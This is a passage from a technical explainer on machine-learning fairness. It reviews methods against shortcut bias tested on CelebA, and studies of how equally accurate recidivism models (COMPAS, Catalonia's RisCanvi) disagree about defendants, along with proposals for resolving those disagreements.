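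The second model starts as a copy of the biased one because the derivation holds only while the examples that break the shortcut have a higher loss than the rest, and a freshly initialized network has about the same loss on both kinds. Han and colleagues tested the effect of copying on another set of face photographs, where the task was to tell young people from old and only 0.5% of training examples broke a link between age and gender. Accuracy on such examples was 76.8% when the second model started as a copy and 55.6% when it did not. Ordinary training reached 55.9%, so the disagreement signal alone did not improve accuracy in this test.

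On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 88.9%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.7%. Blond men are too rare to affect the average much, so if the test photographs have about the same mix as the training ones, accuracy across the other groups combined fell by between four and five points. Two earlier methods that also train without gender labels had already reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy, so the new weight brought no real improvement on this test.

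### Two answers to the same labels

Both methods need at least a few blond men in the training data. Without them, the biased model has nothing to disagree with, and it is impossible to tell from the labels whether the task is about hair or gender. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) handles this case by training one network with two output layers, or heads. Both heads must fit the labelled photographs, but their predictions must be unrelated to each other on a second, unlabelled set in which hair colour and gender are less closely linked.

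Simply rewarding disagreement would not work. A head that always gives the opposite answer to the other disagrees on every photograph while using exactly the same evidence. Lee and colleagues therefore minimise the mutual information between the heads' predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

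Suppose each head classifies half of the unlabelled photographs as blond. The mutual information is $\log 2$ if the heads always agree or always disagree. It is zero if they agree on exactly half of the photographs in each category, as a hair detector and a gender detector would if hair and gender were unrelated in that set.

To choose between the heads, the method by default obtains true labels for the 16 photographs on which they differ most and keeps the more accurate head. The labels are for hair colour, so nobody has to record gender. Labelling random photographs also works but is less efficient. By Lee and colleagues' formula, labelling about 35 random photographs is enough to pick the better of two heads with 95% probability if their error rates differ by 50 percentage points.

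A person can also choose a head by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on. In a test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, one head's heat map covered the digit and the other's covered the vehicle. Hair colour would be harder to distinguish from gender this way, because hair length is a cue to gender and appears in the same part of the image.

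Lee and colleagues tested the method on four CelebA tasks, after removing every training photograph that broke the link between the target attribute and the misleading one. When the target was a slightly open mouth and the misleading attribute was lipstick, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.0% with ordinary training to 85.6% with the method. It rose from 23.0% to 73.5% when the target was heavy make-up and the misleading attribute was big lips, but fell from 71.9% to 67.1% when the target was wavy hair and the misleading attribute was high cheekbones.

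On a similar task with birds and backgrounds, training two networks separately and choosing the better one scored 36.0% in the worst group, against 82.4% for the two heads. Models that differ only by chance can all learn the easiest pattern, so an auditor who wants to see the alternative may have to force one model to learn it.

### What each method must know about groups

LfF does not use gender labels in training, but developers also have to choose settings such as $q$ and when to stop. If they choose these by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (examples set aside for tuning), they need gender labels for that set. Lee and colleagues compared CelebA scores when methods were tuned with and without those labels. Their comparison includes Just Train Twice, a simpler relative of LfF that trains an ordinary model briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples that model misclassified.

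| Method | Other information needed | Worst-group accuracy, tuned with gender labels | Worst-group accuracy, tuned on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | none | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | none | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | unlabelled photographs and a few hair labels | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Without gender labels for tuning, LfF did worse than the ordinary networks above, which scored between 41% and 48%. This badly weakens the claim that LfF can remove a bias nobody has identified. Diversify and Disambiguate was the best of the three without the labels, but it scored only 55%.

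Later tests had similar results. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports a test of Just Train Twice on four datasets, including CelebA. When the researchers selected models by overall accuracy, the method beat ordinary training only on the handwritten-digit dataset.

Group labels can also influence results unnoticed. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) warns that settings copied from earlier studies can carry group information, because those researchers may have used group labels to choose them. Han and colleagues took most of their CelebA settings from an earlier study, so their 88.9% does not show what a developer could achieve without knowing the groups.

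### When the shortcut is not the easiest pattern

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) makes the general point that some assumption is unavoidable if nothing is known about the bias. LfF's assumption is that the network learns the unwanted pattern first. Recent theory gives conditions under which this is true. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives one for a simplified network:

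$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut feature and the relevant feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that follow the shortcut. If 95% follow it, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the relevant feature for the network to learn it faster. If 60% do, it must be five times as strong. So a moderate link between gender and an outcome could distort decisions without being the first thing a network learns.

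*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a shortcut comes to dominate when its link with the label is as strong as possible. The proof assumes that the relevant pattern combines two features, as with the four blocks of people that no straight line could separate, and that the shortcut is simpler. Experiments are still needed to determine whether gender is easier to read from a face photograph than hair colour is.

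LfF also struggles when the training data contains two shortcuts at once, such as age and gender. *BiasEdit* (2026) rebuilt CelebA so that smiling people were mostly young women and unsmiling people were mostly older men. LfF raised worst-group accuracy only from 46.9% to 51.1%, and it lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 62.2% on test photographs with the same mix as the training data.

### Rare examples and wrong labels

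A biased model disagrees with the label both when the person is unusual, such as a blond man, and when the label is wrong, such as "blond" for a dark-haired man. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) deliberately corrupted labels and found that LfF and Just Train Twice gave similar scores to both kinds of example. As the share of wrong labels grew, both methods performed worse than ordinary training.

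Cleaning the data first doesn't solve the problem, because standard cleaning methods also pick out examples that are hard to learn. In Ahn and Yun's tests, these methods removed nearly all the wrong labels but also many of the valuable rare examples.

Ahn and Yun's own method ignores the label and looks for photographs on which the biased model is uncertain. A wrongly labelled dark-haired man is an easy case, since his face and hair both suggest "dark". A blond man should produce more uncertainty, because the two cues conflict. On coloured digits with 10% wrong labels, where 1% of images broke the link between digit and colour, the method raised accuracy from 39.2% to 91.8%. However, it works only if the biased model is not too biased. In the invented example, the model is as confident that the blond man is dark-haired as that the blond woman is blond, so uncertainty would not single him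 out. It would if the model gave him a 0.3 probability of being blond.

*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports an extreme case in which LfF's training collapsed within a few steps and never recovered. Every image of a given digit had the same colour, and the researchers then replaced some labels at random. Only the wrongly labelled images therefore contradicted the colour shortcut, and LfF would have given them more weight.

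*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) cites evidence that CelebA's labels are often subjective and that annotators apply them inconsistently. If 1% of the hair labels were wrong, about 1,600 training photographs would be mislabeled, more than the number showing blond men. A person therefore has to look at the flagged photographs before concluding that a model uses gender as a shortcut. Nam and colleagues suggest using hard examples this way, to discover biases that nobody had thought of.

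### Results up to late 2026

Several newer methods are meant to make the biased model a better detector. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* replaces it with a group of biased models trained on resampled data, and gives more weight to examples that are difficult across the group. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains the biased model on synthetic images, so that it cannot memorise the real ones, and then flags the real images it gets wrong.

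Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, argue that errors and losses do not distinguish shortcuts from wrong labels or ordinary difficulty. They compare how several networks, trained for different purposes, arrange the same examples, and use each network to find examples that sit closer to another category than to their own. The method then suppresses the difference found this way in the model being repaired and keeps the examples that return to their labelled category. An unusual photograph gets extra weight only if it passes this test. On the four standard benchmarks, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy of the compared methods that use no group labels in training.

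On CelebA, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports 91.8% accuracy in the worst group without group labels. Group DRO reached 88.3% with those labels, but the new method uses a different type of network, so some of the gain may come from better general-purpose image features. Repairing a finished model without retraining is much harder. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports an increase from 43.4% to 53.8% when doing this without gender labels.

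High scores on this test may not carry over to other tasks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found only a mild correlation between methods' results on CelebA and on Waterbirds, the other popular test. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined, and Li and colleagues note that the labeled attribute may not be the shortcut a model uses. A network could reach 90% accuracy for blond men and still fail for older blond people, which the CelebA hair test would not detect.

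## Recidivism scores in the United States and Catalonia

Many courts and prisons use recidivism scores, which estimate the chance that a person will offend again, in decisions about bail, parole and prison conditions. Nobody can check the prediction when the decision is made, as they could check a hair-colour label against a photograph, because the outcome lies in the future. If equally accurate models disagree about a defendant, that person's liberty may depend on which model a developer happened to pick.

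Studies of this risk report very different figures, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers searched for models and what they counted. On one set of US records, 44% of people could receive a different prediction from a competing model. In Catalonia, two models drawn at random from a pool of 78 agreed about a person 91% of the time.

### How to find the most contrary model

Marx and colleagues built eight datasets from three US sources: a federal survey of felony defendants in large cities, a federal study of prisoners released in 1994, and the COMPAS records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. COMPAS is a commercial risk score used in US courts. Marx and colleagues used the records to train their own models instead of testing that score. Their models predict rearrest from facts such as age, sex, prior offences and the current charge.

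All their models were linear. Such a model gives each fact a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a person, and predicts rearrest if the total is above zero. An obvious way to look for competing models is to train many and compare them, but that misses every model the training procedure happens not to produce. Marx and colleagues instead searched all linear models at once. To calculate discrepancy, they looked for the model $h$ that agrees with the current model $h_0$ on as few people as possible while staying within the tolerance $\varepsilon$:

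$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)=h_0(x_i)]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat R(h)\le\hat R(h_0)+\varepsilon$$

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the new model's weights and, for each person, a variable $a_i$ that is 1 if the two models agree about that person and 0 if they don't. A constraint ties each $a_i$ to the weights. With $s(x_i)$ for the new model's total and $h_0(x_i)$ equal to +1 or −1, it is

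$$M_i\,a_i\ \ge\ \gamma+h_0(x_i)\,s(x_i),$$

where $\gamma$ is a tiny positive number and $M_i$ is a large one. If the new total has the same sign as the old prediction, the right-hand side is positive, so $a_i$ has to be 1. If the signs differ, the right-hand side is negative (unless the total is almost exactly zero) and $a_i$ can be 0. Because the program minimises the sum of the $a_i$, it sets each one to 0 wherever it can.

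Trying every combination of zeros and ones would take far too long. A solver instead fixes a few of the variables, calculates the best result that any solution with those values could reach, and discards all of those solutions if that result can't beat the best model found so far. When none of the remaining solutions can do better, the solver has proved that its best model is optimal. If it runs out of time first (Marx and colleagues allowed six hours), it gives a range that must contain the best possible result.

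Ambiguity needs a separate search for each person. The solver looks for the most accurate linear model that gives person $i$ the opposite prediction:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \hat R(h)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad h(x_i)\ne h_0(x_i)$$

Suppose the current model errs on 32.7% of people. Reversing the prediction for Ana might require a model that errs on 32.9%, and reversing it for Ben might require one that errs on 35%. Only Ana's prediction depends on the choice of model at a tolerance of one percentage point, but both predictions do at three points. One search per person is therefore enough to calculate ambiguity at every tolerance.

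### What the search found in the COMPAS records

The best linear model for predicting any rearrest in the COMPAS data misclassified 32.7% of the people it was trained on and 33.4% of those held back for testing. Marx and colleagues had duplicated records of the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, so random guessing would have been wrong half the time.

At a tolerance of one point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%, so a court could switch to a single model that was almost as accurate and change the prediction for about one person in six. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets, so the COMPAS result is towards the high end.

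Marx and colleagues also trained 1,100 logistic regressions, a standard type of linear model, with different settings. Among the competing models in that collection, discrepancy was only 7% and ambiguity was 10%. The exact search found more than four times as much ambiguity with the same data and type of model, so a limited search can miss most of the conflicts.

Two of the models gave quite different weights to a defendant's age. In the best model, being 25 or younger added 0.5 points, while having two or more prior offences added 16.4. In the model that changed the most predictions, being 25 or younger added 7.7 points and having two or more prior offences added 7.4. The error rates of these two models differ by less than one percentage point.

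All of the models that Marx and colleagues printed also subtract points for being female. Comparing the models' predictions would not reveal this reliance on sex, but anyone reading the weights would see it immediately.

Error rates cap discrepancy at twice the best model's error plus the tolerance, which for COMPAS is

$$2\times32.7\%+1\%=66.4\%.$$

Reaching that cap would require the two models to make their mistakes on entirely different people. The actual figure of 17% is about a quarter of the cap, so most of the mistakes must overlap. The most contrary model erred on 33.6% of people and disagreed with the best one about 16.8%. If both models are wrong about a share $w$, then

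$$(32.7\%-w)+(33.6\%-w)=16.8\%,\qquad\text{so } w\approx24.8\%.$$

Even a model chosen to disagree as much as possible repeated about three-quarters of the best model's mistakes. An auditor who checked only the people on whom the two models disagreed would miss most of the errors.

Selecting for fairness also leaves many models to choose from. When Marx and colleagues compared the COMPAS models by the gap in accuracy between African Americans and other ethnic groups, 102 models had a gap within one percentage point of the smallest.

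### Whether an unequal burden is discrimination

When predicting violent rearrest, some competing model would reverse the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians. Marx and colleagues describe this as an unequal burden, because the choice of model affects a larger share of African Americans.

There is a good argument for calling this disparity discrimination. If a developer picks one model without looking at the alternatives, that choice decides the outcome for nearly twice as large a share of African Americans. They also have more reason to contest their predictions, but a defendant usually cannot find the competing model that would support an appeal.

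But ambiguity doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, as the example of the blue and green groups showed. A group with a larger burden could even be treated more leniently, if the court's model resolved most of the group's contested cases in the defendants' favour.

A group can also have more contested predictions because more of its members are near the decision threshold. Suppose competing models disagree about everyone whose estimated risk is between 45% and 55%, and about no one else. If 60% of one group and 30% of another fall in that range, those same shares will have contested predictions, even if every model treats people with the same record identically. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, found that ambiguity was high for people with an estimated risk near 50% in all seven datasets they examined.

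They also found in artificial data that a minority with different patterns from the majority was more exposed to conflicting predictions. One reason may be that mistakes about a small group barely affect overall accuracy, as with the blond men in CelebA. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a model can get an extra 20% of the group wrong and still have an overall accuracy within a tolerance of one percentage point.

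However, group size can't easily explain the 72.9%, because African Americans are the largest group in ProPublica's data. Nearness to the threshold is a more plausible explanation, but it could itself result partly from label bias. If police arrest people in one group more often for the same behaviour, a model trained on arrests will overestimate that group's risk, which may push people in that group towards the threshold. Competing models trained on the same arrests would share this bias.

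Which group is more affected also depends on the measure. Watson-Daniels and colleagues compared risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, and counted a conflict when a competing model changed someone's estimated risk by at least 20 percentage points. Two models can both place a person below the threshold while one estimates a risk of 9% and the other 40%, a difference that could matter a great deal to a judge who sees the score. On the COMPAS data for any rearrest, ambiguity by this measure was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics.

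These figures don't contradict the earlier ones, because the outcome, the definition of a conflict and the tolerance were all different. But they mean that changing the measure could change which group an auditor names as the most burdened. The unequal burden is best treated as a reason to investigate. It would be stronger evidence of discrimination if the deployed model resolved contested cases against one group more often, or if people with similar scores faced different amounts of disagreement depending on their group.

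### The RisCanvi study

RisCanvi is a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner to assign a low, medium or high risk level. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff consider this level in their evaluations, which judges consider when they decide on parole. An outside audit in 2024 found that the tool missed many people who later reoffended, and that its false positive rates differed considerably between Spanish nationals and foreigners.

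In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo looked for better models and measured how much the models disagreed. Their models predict whether a person will return to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime, rather than whether the person will be arrested. Such returns are hard to identify because some people go back to prison for crimes committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the legal rules to label the data, and researchers at the Catalan justice department helped them correct it until its labels matched the researchers' own. The dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019.

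Returning to prison is a better measure of reoffending than arrest, since it normally requires a conviction. It can still be biased if police or courts treat groups differently, and it excludes unsolved crimes.

Singh and Castillo searched for models in two steps. They first looked for an accurate scoring system with small whole-number weights, such as 3 points for one problem and 7 for another. No weight could be negative, and every fact was coded so that a higher value meant greater risk. Progress in rehabilitation could therefore never raise a prisoner's score. Then they looked for models whose balanced error (the average of the false positive and false negative rates) was within a small tolerance of the first one, but which had smaller gaps between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The quantity to minimise was the larger of two gaps:

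$$\Delta(h)=\max\Big\{\max_{G,G'}\big|\mathrm{FPR}_G-\mathrm{FPR}_{G'}\big|,\ \max_{G,G'}\big|\mathrm{FNR}_G-\mathrm{FNR}_{G'}\big|\Big\}$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates within a group. If three groups have false positive rates of 40%, 44% and 49%, and false negative rates of 20%, 22% and 26%, the largest gaps are 9 and 6 points, so $\Delta$ is 9 points. The search only has to track the highest and lowest rate of each kind, because no two groups can differ by more than that.

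Singh and Castillo ran the search from ten starting models and kept every model that came within 5% of the smallest gap found. At a tolerance of one percentage point, this produced 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. Of those people, 29% returned to prison within five years.

Average self-consistency was 91%, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people, even though the models' weights varied widely. The disagreements were concentrated among people whose scores were close to the threshold.

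All of the 9% average disagreement comes from the roughly 30% of people on whom the models are not unanimous. For those people, two randomly chosen models disagree about 30% of the time. A 64 to 14 split among the 78 models would produce about the same rate, so a typical contested case is far from an even split.

### The least that models can agree

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo calculated the lowest average agreement that a set of models could have, given how often the models are wrong. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, the other $K-r$ are right. Every pairing of a wrong model with a right one is a disagreement, so there are $r(K-r)$ of them. Average agreement is lowest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people, which gives

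$$\text{average self-consistency}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$.

For two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, $K=2$ and $\mu=\delta=0.6$. The bound is

$$1-\frac{0.6\times1.4-0.6\times0.4}{1}=1-(0.84-0.24)=0.4.$$

If two models are each wrong about 30 of 100 people, and their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 60 people and agree on the other 40. Any overlap between the mistakes raises the agreement. If both models are wrong about the same 30 people, they agree on all 100.

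If 78 models are each wrong 30% of the time, their average agreement cannot fall below about 57%. This minimum is higher than for two models because 78 models cannot all make their mistakes on different people. Singh and Castillo's figure of 91% is well above the minimum, so the models tended to be wrong about the same people, and their high agreement is as much a sign of shared mistakes as of reliable predictions.

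### Why the two studies differ

The figures of 44% and 91% measure different things, and a fairer comparison narrows the gap. If the 78 models are not unanimous about a person, at least one of them disagrees with whichever model the prison might choose. Ambiguity within the RisCanvi pool was therefore about 30%, lower than the 44% from the exact search on COMPAS but three times the 10% that Marx and colleagues found with ordinary logistic regressions. On this measure, RisCanvi's models do not appear to have had unusually few conflicts.

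The searches also had different aims. Marx and colleagues asked whether any linear model within the tolerance would reverse a person's prediction, and built that model if it existed. Singh and Castillo searched for models with small gaps between groups, then measured how much those models disagreed. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether some other acceptable model could reverse a given prisoner's prediction. On COMPAS, the exact search found conflicts for an additional 34% of people, which suggests how much this limitation can matter.

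The RisCanvi models also had to meet more requirements than the COMPAS models, which only had to be accurate and could give a fact any weight, even a weight that made little sense. Singh and Castillo excluded models with negative weights or large gaps between groups, and they suggest this may have removed many of the models that would have disagreed.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The datasets also differ in country, outcome and the facts recorded about each person, and any of these differences could affect agreement. Running the exact search on the Catalan data with and without the extra requirements would test the explanation directly.

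### Giving prisoners the lowest risk

Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreements between models by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. For yes-or-no predictions, this means a person counts as high risk only if all 78 models classify them that way. They base the rule on the legal principle *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favour of the defendant. They also describe it as a built-in appeal, because it automatically gives prisoners the result they could have won by finding a more favourable model themselves.

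They compared the rule with the current RisCanvi model, with a single scoring system from the first step of their search, and with CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. The outside audit had recommended CatBoost as a replacement. These are the results for people released in 2019:

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates |
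|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi model | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points |
| Single scoring system | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest-risk rule | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points |

A false positive here is a person whom the method classifies as high risk but who does not return to prison. The current model misses 84% of the people who do return. It looks accurate only because it classifies nearly everyone as low risk and most people don't return.

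For every 1,000 releases, replacing the single scoring system with the lowest-risk rule would falsely label about 108 fewer people as high-risk. It would also label as low-risk about 41 more people who do return to prison. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary imprisonment against new crimes. The rule's higher accuracy is not enough to show that it is, because accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

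Comparing models may also account for less of the improvement than it seems to. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people who return and for people who don't, was 70.6% for the rule and 70.0% for the single scoring system. The rule mainly exchanged one kind of mistake for another, and a prison could do much the same by raising one model's threshold. Singh and Castillo found that the rule had better balanced accuracy than averaging the models, choosing one at random or taking the highest risk, but a single model with a higher threshold would have been a more demanding comparison.

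The training data gave the lenient rule a further advantage. It takes five years to confirm that someone has stayed out of prison for five years, so for releases between 2015 and 2018, Singh and Castillo included only people who had already returned. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data were recidivists, compared with 29% in the test data. Models trained on such data tend to predict too many returns, and a rule that lowers everyone's predicted risk partly corrects for this. Singh and Castillo point out that any prison training a model on recent releases would face the same problem.

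The gap of 0.5 points may also be unstable, since the rule's gap in false positive rates was 14.2 points in the training data. A gap that varies this much from one set of people to another could easily be larger again for people released the next year.

The lowest-risk rule calls people high risk only when every model does, so its false positive rate of 27.8% is also the share of non-returning prisoners whom all 78 models wrongly called high risk, about 370 people. All the models also correctly called a similar number of returning prisoners high risk, so their unanimous high-risk predictions were right only about half the time. No method of resolving disagreements between models can correct a mistake that every model makes.

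### Giving everyone the most favourable outcome

The lowest-risk rule is an instance of a more general idea. Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-model Fairness*, call a model fair in this sense if no equally accurate model of the same type would treat anyone differently. Where models do conflict, they consider giving each person the best outcome that any of them offers. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of equally accurate models and 1 is the outcome people want, the combined model is

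$$f^*(x)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}f(x).$$

They liken this to the presumption of innocence. If the models disagree about whether a person is a danger, the evidence is not convincing enough to act on. They also see a difficulty with the analogy, because if 99 models predict the unfavourable outcome and one does not, it is not obvious that the one should decide the case.

The combined model gives the favourable outcome to anyone who would receive it from at least one of its members. It therefore wrongly denies that outcome no more often than any single member does, but wrongly grants it at least as often. Sokol and colleagues measured the net effect on three public datasets about credit and income, using models that other researchers had already trained. Accuracy fell in nearly all cases, by up to 15%.

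The loss grows as the set of models gets larger or more flexible. A very flexible model can change one person's prediction without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy. If the set contains such a model for every person, everyone receives the favourable outcome and the predictions become useless.

This can happen even with simple models. In the earlier example of 100 loan applicants, every applicant is approved by at least one of the four straight-line classifiers. The combined model would therefore lend to all 100 people, including the 50 who default. Its accuracy would be 50%, compared with 75% for each classifier alone.

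Under the lowest-risk rule, adding a model can lower a person's predicted risk but never raise it, so the error rates in the table depend on stopping at these 78 models. After a longer search, the prison would release more people. The outcome is then partly arbitrary again, because it depends on how long the developer searched. A prison that adopted the rule would therefore have to fix the pool of models in advance.

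Sokol and colleagues recommend limiting which models qualify, using requirements suited to the decision. Singh and Castillo's ban on negative weights is a good example, because it rules out models that would penalise a prisoner for making progress. Sokol and colleagues also suggest that people who receive an unfavourable decision, or an oversight body acting for them, could challenge it by producing an equally accurate model that decides otherwise. For this to work, the developer would have to release the training data or give the oversight body access to it, and state beforehand which models count.

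The rule also causes a problem when prisoners are assessed more than once. Singh and Castillo note that a prisoner's second score may come from a different model than the first. If the second model gives little weight to education, for example, a prisoner who has completed a course may see no improvement in their score.

### Averaging, reconciling and choosing at random

Averaging the models or taking a majority vote gives everyone a single answer without favouring either side. Unlike the four classifiers in the earlier example, the RisCanvi models mostly made the same mistakes, so averaging could correct fewer of them. The lowest-risk rule always bases a person's score on one list of points, which is easier for a prisoner or a judge to follow than an average of 78 scoring systems.

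Averaging the models' predictions can also hide their disagreement. A prisoner whom 40 models label high risk and 38 label low risk gets the same label as one whom all 78 label high risk, and may never learn that the case was close. One remedy is to let the combined model abstain when its members disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports that this reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy in medicine. But someone still has to make the decision. If a parole board delays release because there is no prediction, abstaining has the same effect as a high-risk label.

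Reconciling the models is a more ambitious approach. Suppose one model gives a group of similar defendants an average risk of 30% and another gives the same group 50%. At least one of them must be wrong about how many will be rearrested, and past records for the group can help show which. An algorithm called Reconcile finds such groups, corrects the model that fits the records worse, and repeats. In tests reported in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), it quickly made models almost identical in all their predictions. It works on two models at a time, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) explains, so a pool of 78 would need a further procedure.

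Reconcile has an advantage over averaging because it uses evidence about outcomes to decide which model to change, but errors in that evidence carry over into its predictions. If police arrest one group too often, two models that disagree about the group's risk will converge on the inflated arrest rate. This removes their disagreement, which was the one visible sign that the prediction was open to question.

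Some philosophers prefer to choose at random. When several people have an equal claim to something scarce, a lottery treats them equally and addresses Creel and Hellman's worry that the same people could be excluded everywhere. This argument suits jobs and university places better than prison. Low-risk labels are not scarce in the same way, because giving one to a prisoner doesn't require denying one to somebody else. Under random choice, two prisoners with identical records could also receive different labels.

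### What members of the public prefer

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 US adults how an organisation should decide when two equally good models disagree. Each participant considered one of eight situations, such as a tax audit, a scan for tumours or an upgrade to a first-class seat. They then saw pairs of solutions, drawn from a list of up to six, and chose one from each pair. A solution with average appeal would win half of its pairings.

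| What to do when the models disagree | Share of pairings won |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 79.5% |
| Train a more complex model | about 60% |
| Give the person the favourable outcome | about 58% |
| Keep using the original model | about 42% |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | about 33% |
| Choose at random | 27.9% |

Before participants saw the list, they answered an open question in which 244 of the 358 suggested involving a person and only 21 suggested defaulting to the favourable outcome. The preference for a human expert was about ten percentage points stronger when the stakes were high.

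The low score for random choice is a problem for the philosophers' proposal. It is also slightly puzzling that participants preferred to keep the original model, because for someone who faces a single decision and knows nothing about either model, keeping the original is as unpredictable as tossing a coin. Meyer and colleagues suggest that participants may value a consistent system that somebody can be held responsible for.

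None of the eight situations involved criminal justice, so the survey doesn't directly measure support for the lowest-risk rule. Support for that rule may be lower than 58%. When the decision was about a punishment, such as putting an employee on probation, participants liked the favourable default less than when it was about a reward, and were more willing to accept the unfavourable one. This is the reverse of *favor rei*, which requires the most caution when the decision is a punishment.

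Learning about model disagreement did not significantly change how fair participants thought the systems were overall. Their confidence that a system would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to see it used rose by 0.13. The changes may have been small partly because the idea was abstract. The researchers expect that ratings would have been lower if they had told participants that the models disagreed about them personally.

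The most popular way to resolve disagreements between models is to ask a human expert, but this takes a lot of staff time. With models disagreeing on about 30% of predictions, prison staff in Catalonia would have had to review the cases of about 560 of the 1,881 people released in 2019. Meyer and colleagues suggest using a combined model to settle the easier conflicts and leaving the rest to a person.

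In Catalonia, however, staff already review every RisCanvi score and can overrule it. Singh and Castillo cite research showing that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending, so a reviewer may decide doubtful cases against the prisoner. They also cite press reports of cases in which prosecutors used the original high RisCanvi score to oppose parole, even though staff had lowered it and explained why.

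## Benchmark models retrained on resampled data

Singh and Castillo searched for competing models of one set of prison records. Cooper and colleagues instead kept the training method the same and varied the records. This let them measure how much a person's prediction, or a gap between two groups, depends on who happened to be in the training data.

### One hundred and one models per dataset

Their technique, bootstrapping, imitates drawing fresh data from the same population. For example, from a training set of 5,000 people, a program draws 5,000 records at random, allowing repeats, and trains a model on them. Some people appear several times in the draw, and about 37% don't appear at all. Cooper and colleagues did this 101 times, ran all 101 models on the same test group, and calculated each person's self-consistency (the chance that two of the models agree about that person). They repeated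 this for ten different splits of the data into training and test sets.

Researchers often test fairness methods on the same few datasets. Cooper and colleagues used the COMPAS records, German and Taiwanese credit data, and "Old Adult", where the task is to predict from 1990s US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. They added newer census data from California and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. They trained several million models of five types, from logistic regression to neural networks.

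With random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of defendants had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so their predictions were close to a coin toss. About half of all defendants were below 0.7, which means that for each of them, at least 19 of the 101 models predicted the opposite of the majority.

A developer's real choice may be less erratic than this, because each bootstrapped model is trained on only about 63% of the people in the training set, and the models were not required to be equally accurate.

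The COMPAS disagreement fell almost equally on white and non-white defendants. Cooper and colleagues plotted the distribution of self-consistency for each group and measured the area between the two curves. If one group is less consistent throughout the distribution, this area equals the difference in average self-consistency. The area was only 0.007 on COMPAS but 0.127 on Old Adult, where predictions for men were more arbitrary than predictions for women. Old Adult had the larger gap even though it had much less disagreement overall, with self-consistency above 0.9 for most people.

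### Gaps that depend on the training run

Suppose three models trained by the same method have false positive rates that differ between two groups by +5, −3 and +1 percentage points, an average of +1. A researcher who trained only the first model would report a clear bias against one group, while one who trained only the second would report a bias against the other.

Cooper and colleagues think this has happened often in fairness research, where experiments typically rely on a handful of models. Their individual models had very different error rates for the same group, but most gaps between groups were close to zero when averaged across models, even without a fairness correction. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates averaged 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. On Old Adult, one of two exceptions, random forests misclassified 21.2% of men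 and 9.0% of women, and the standard deviation of that gap was only 0.4 points.

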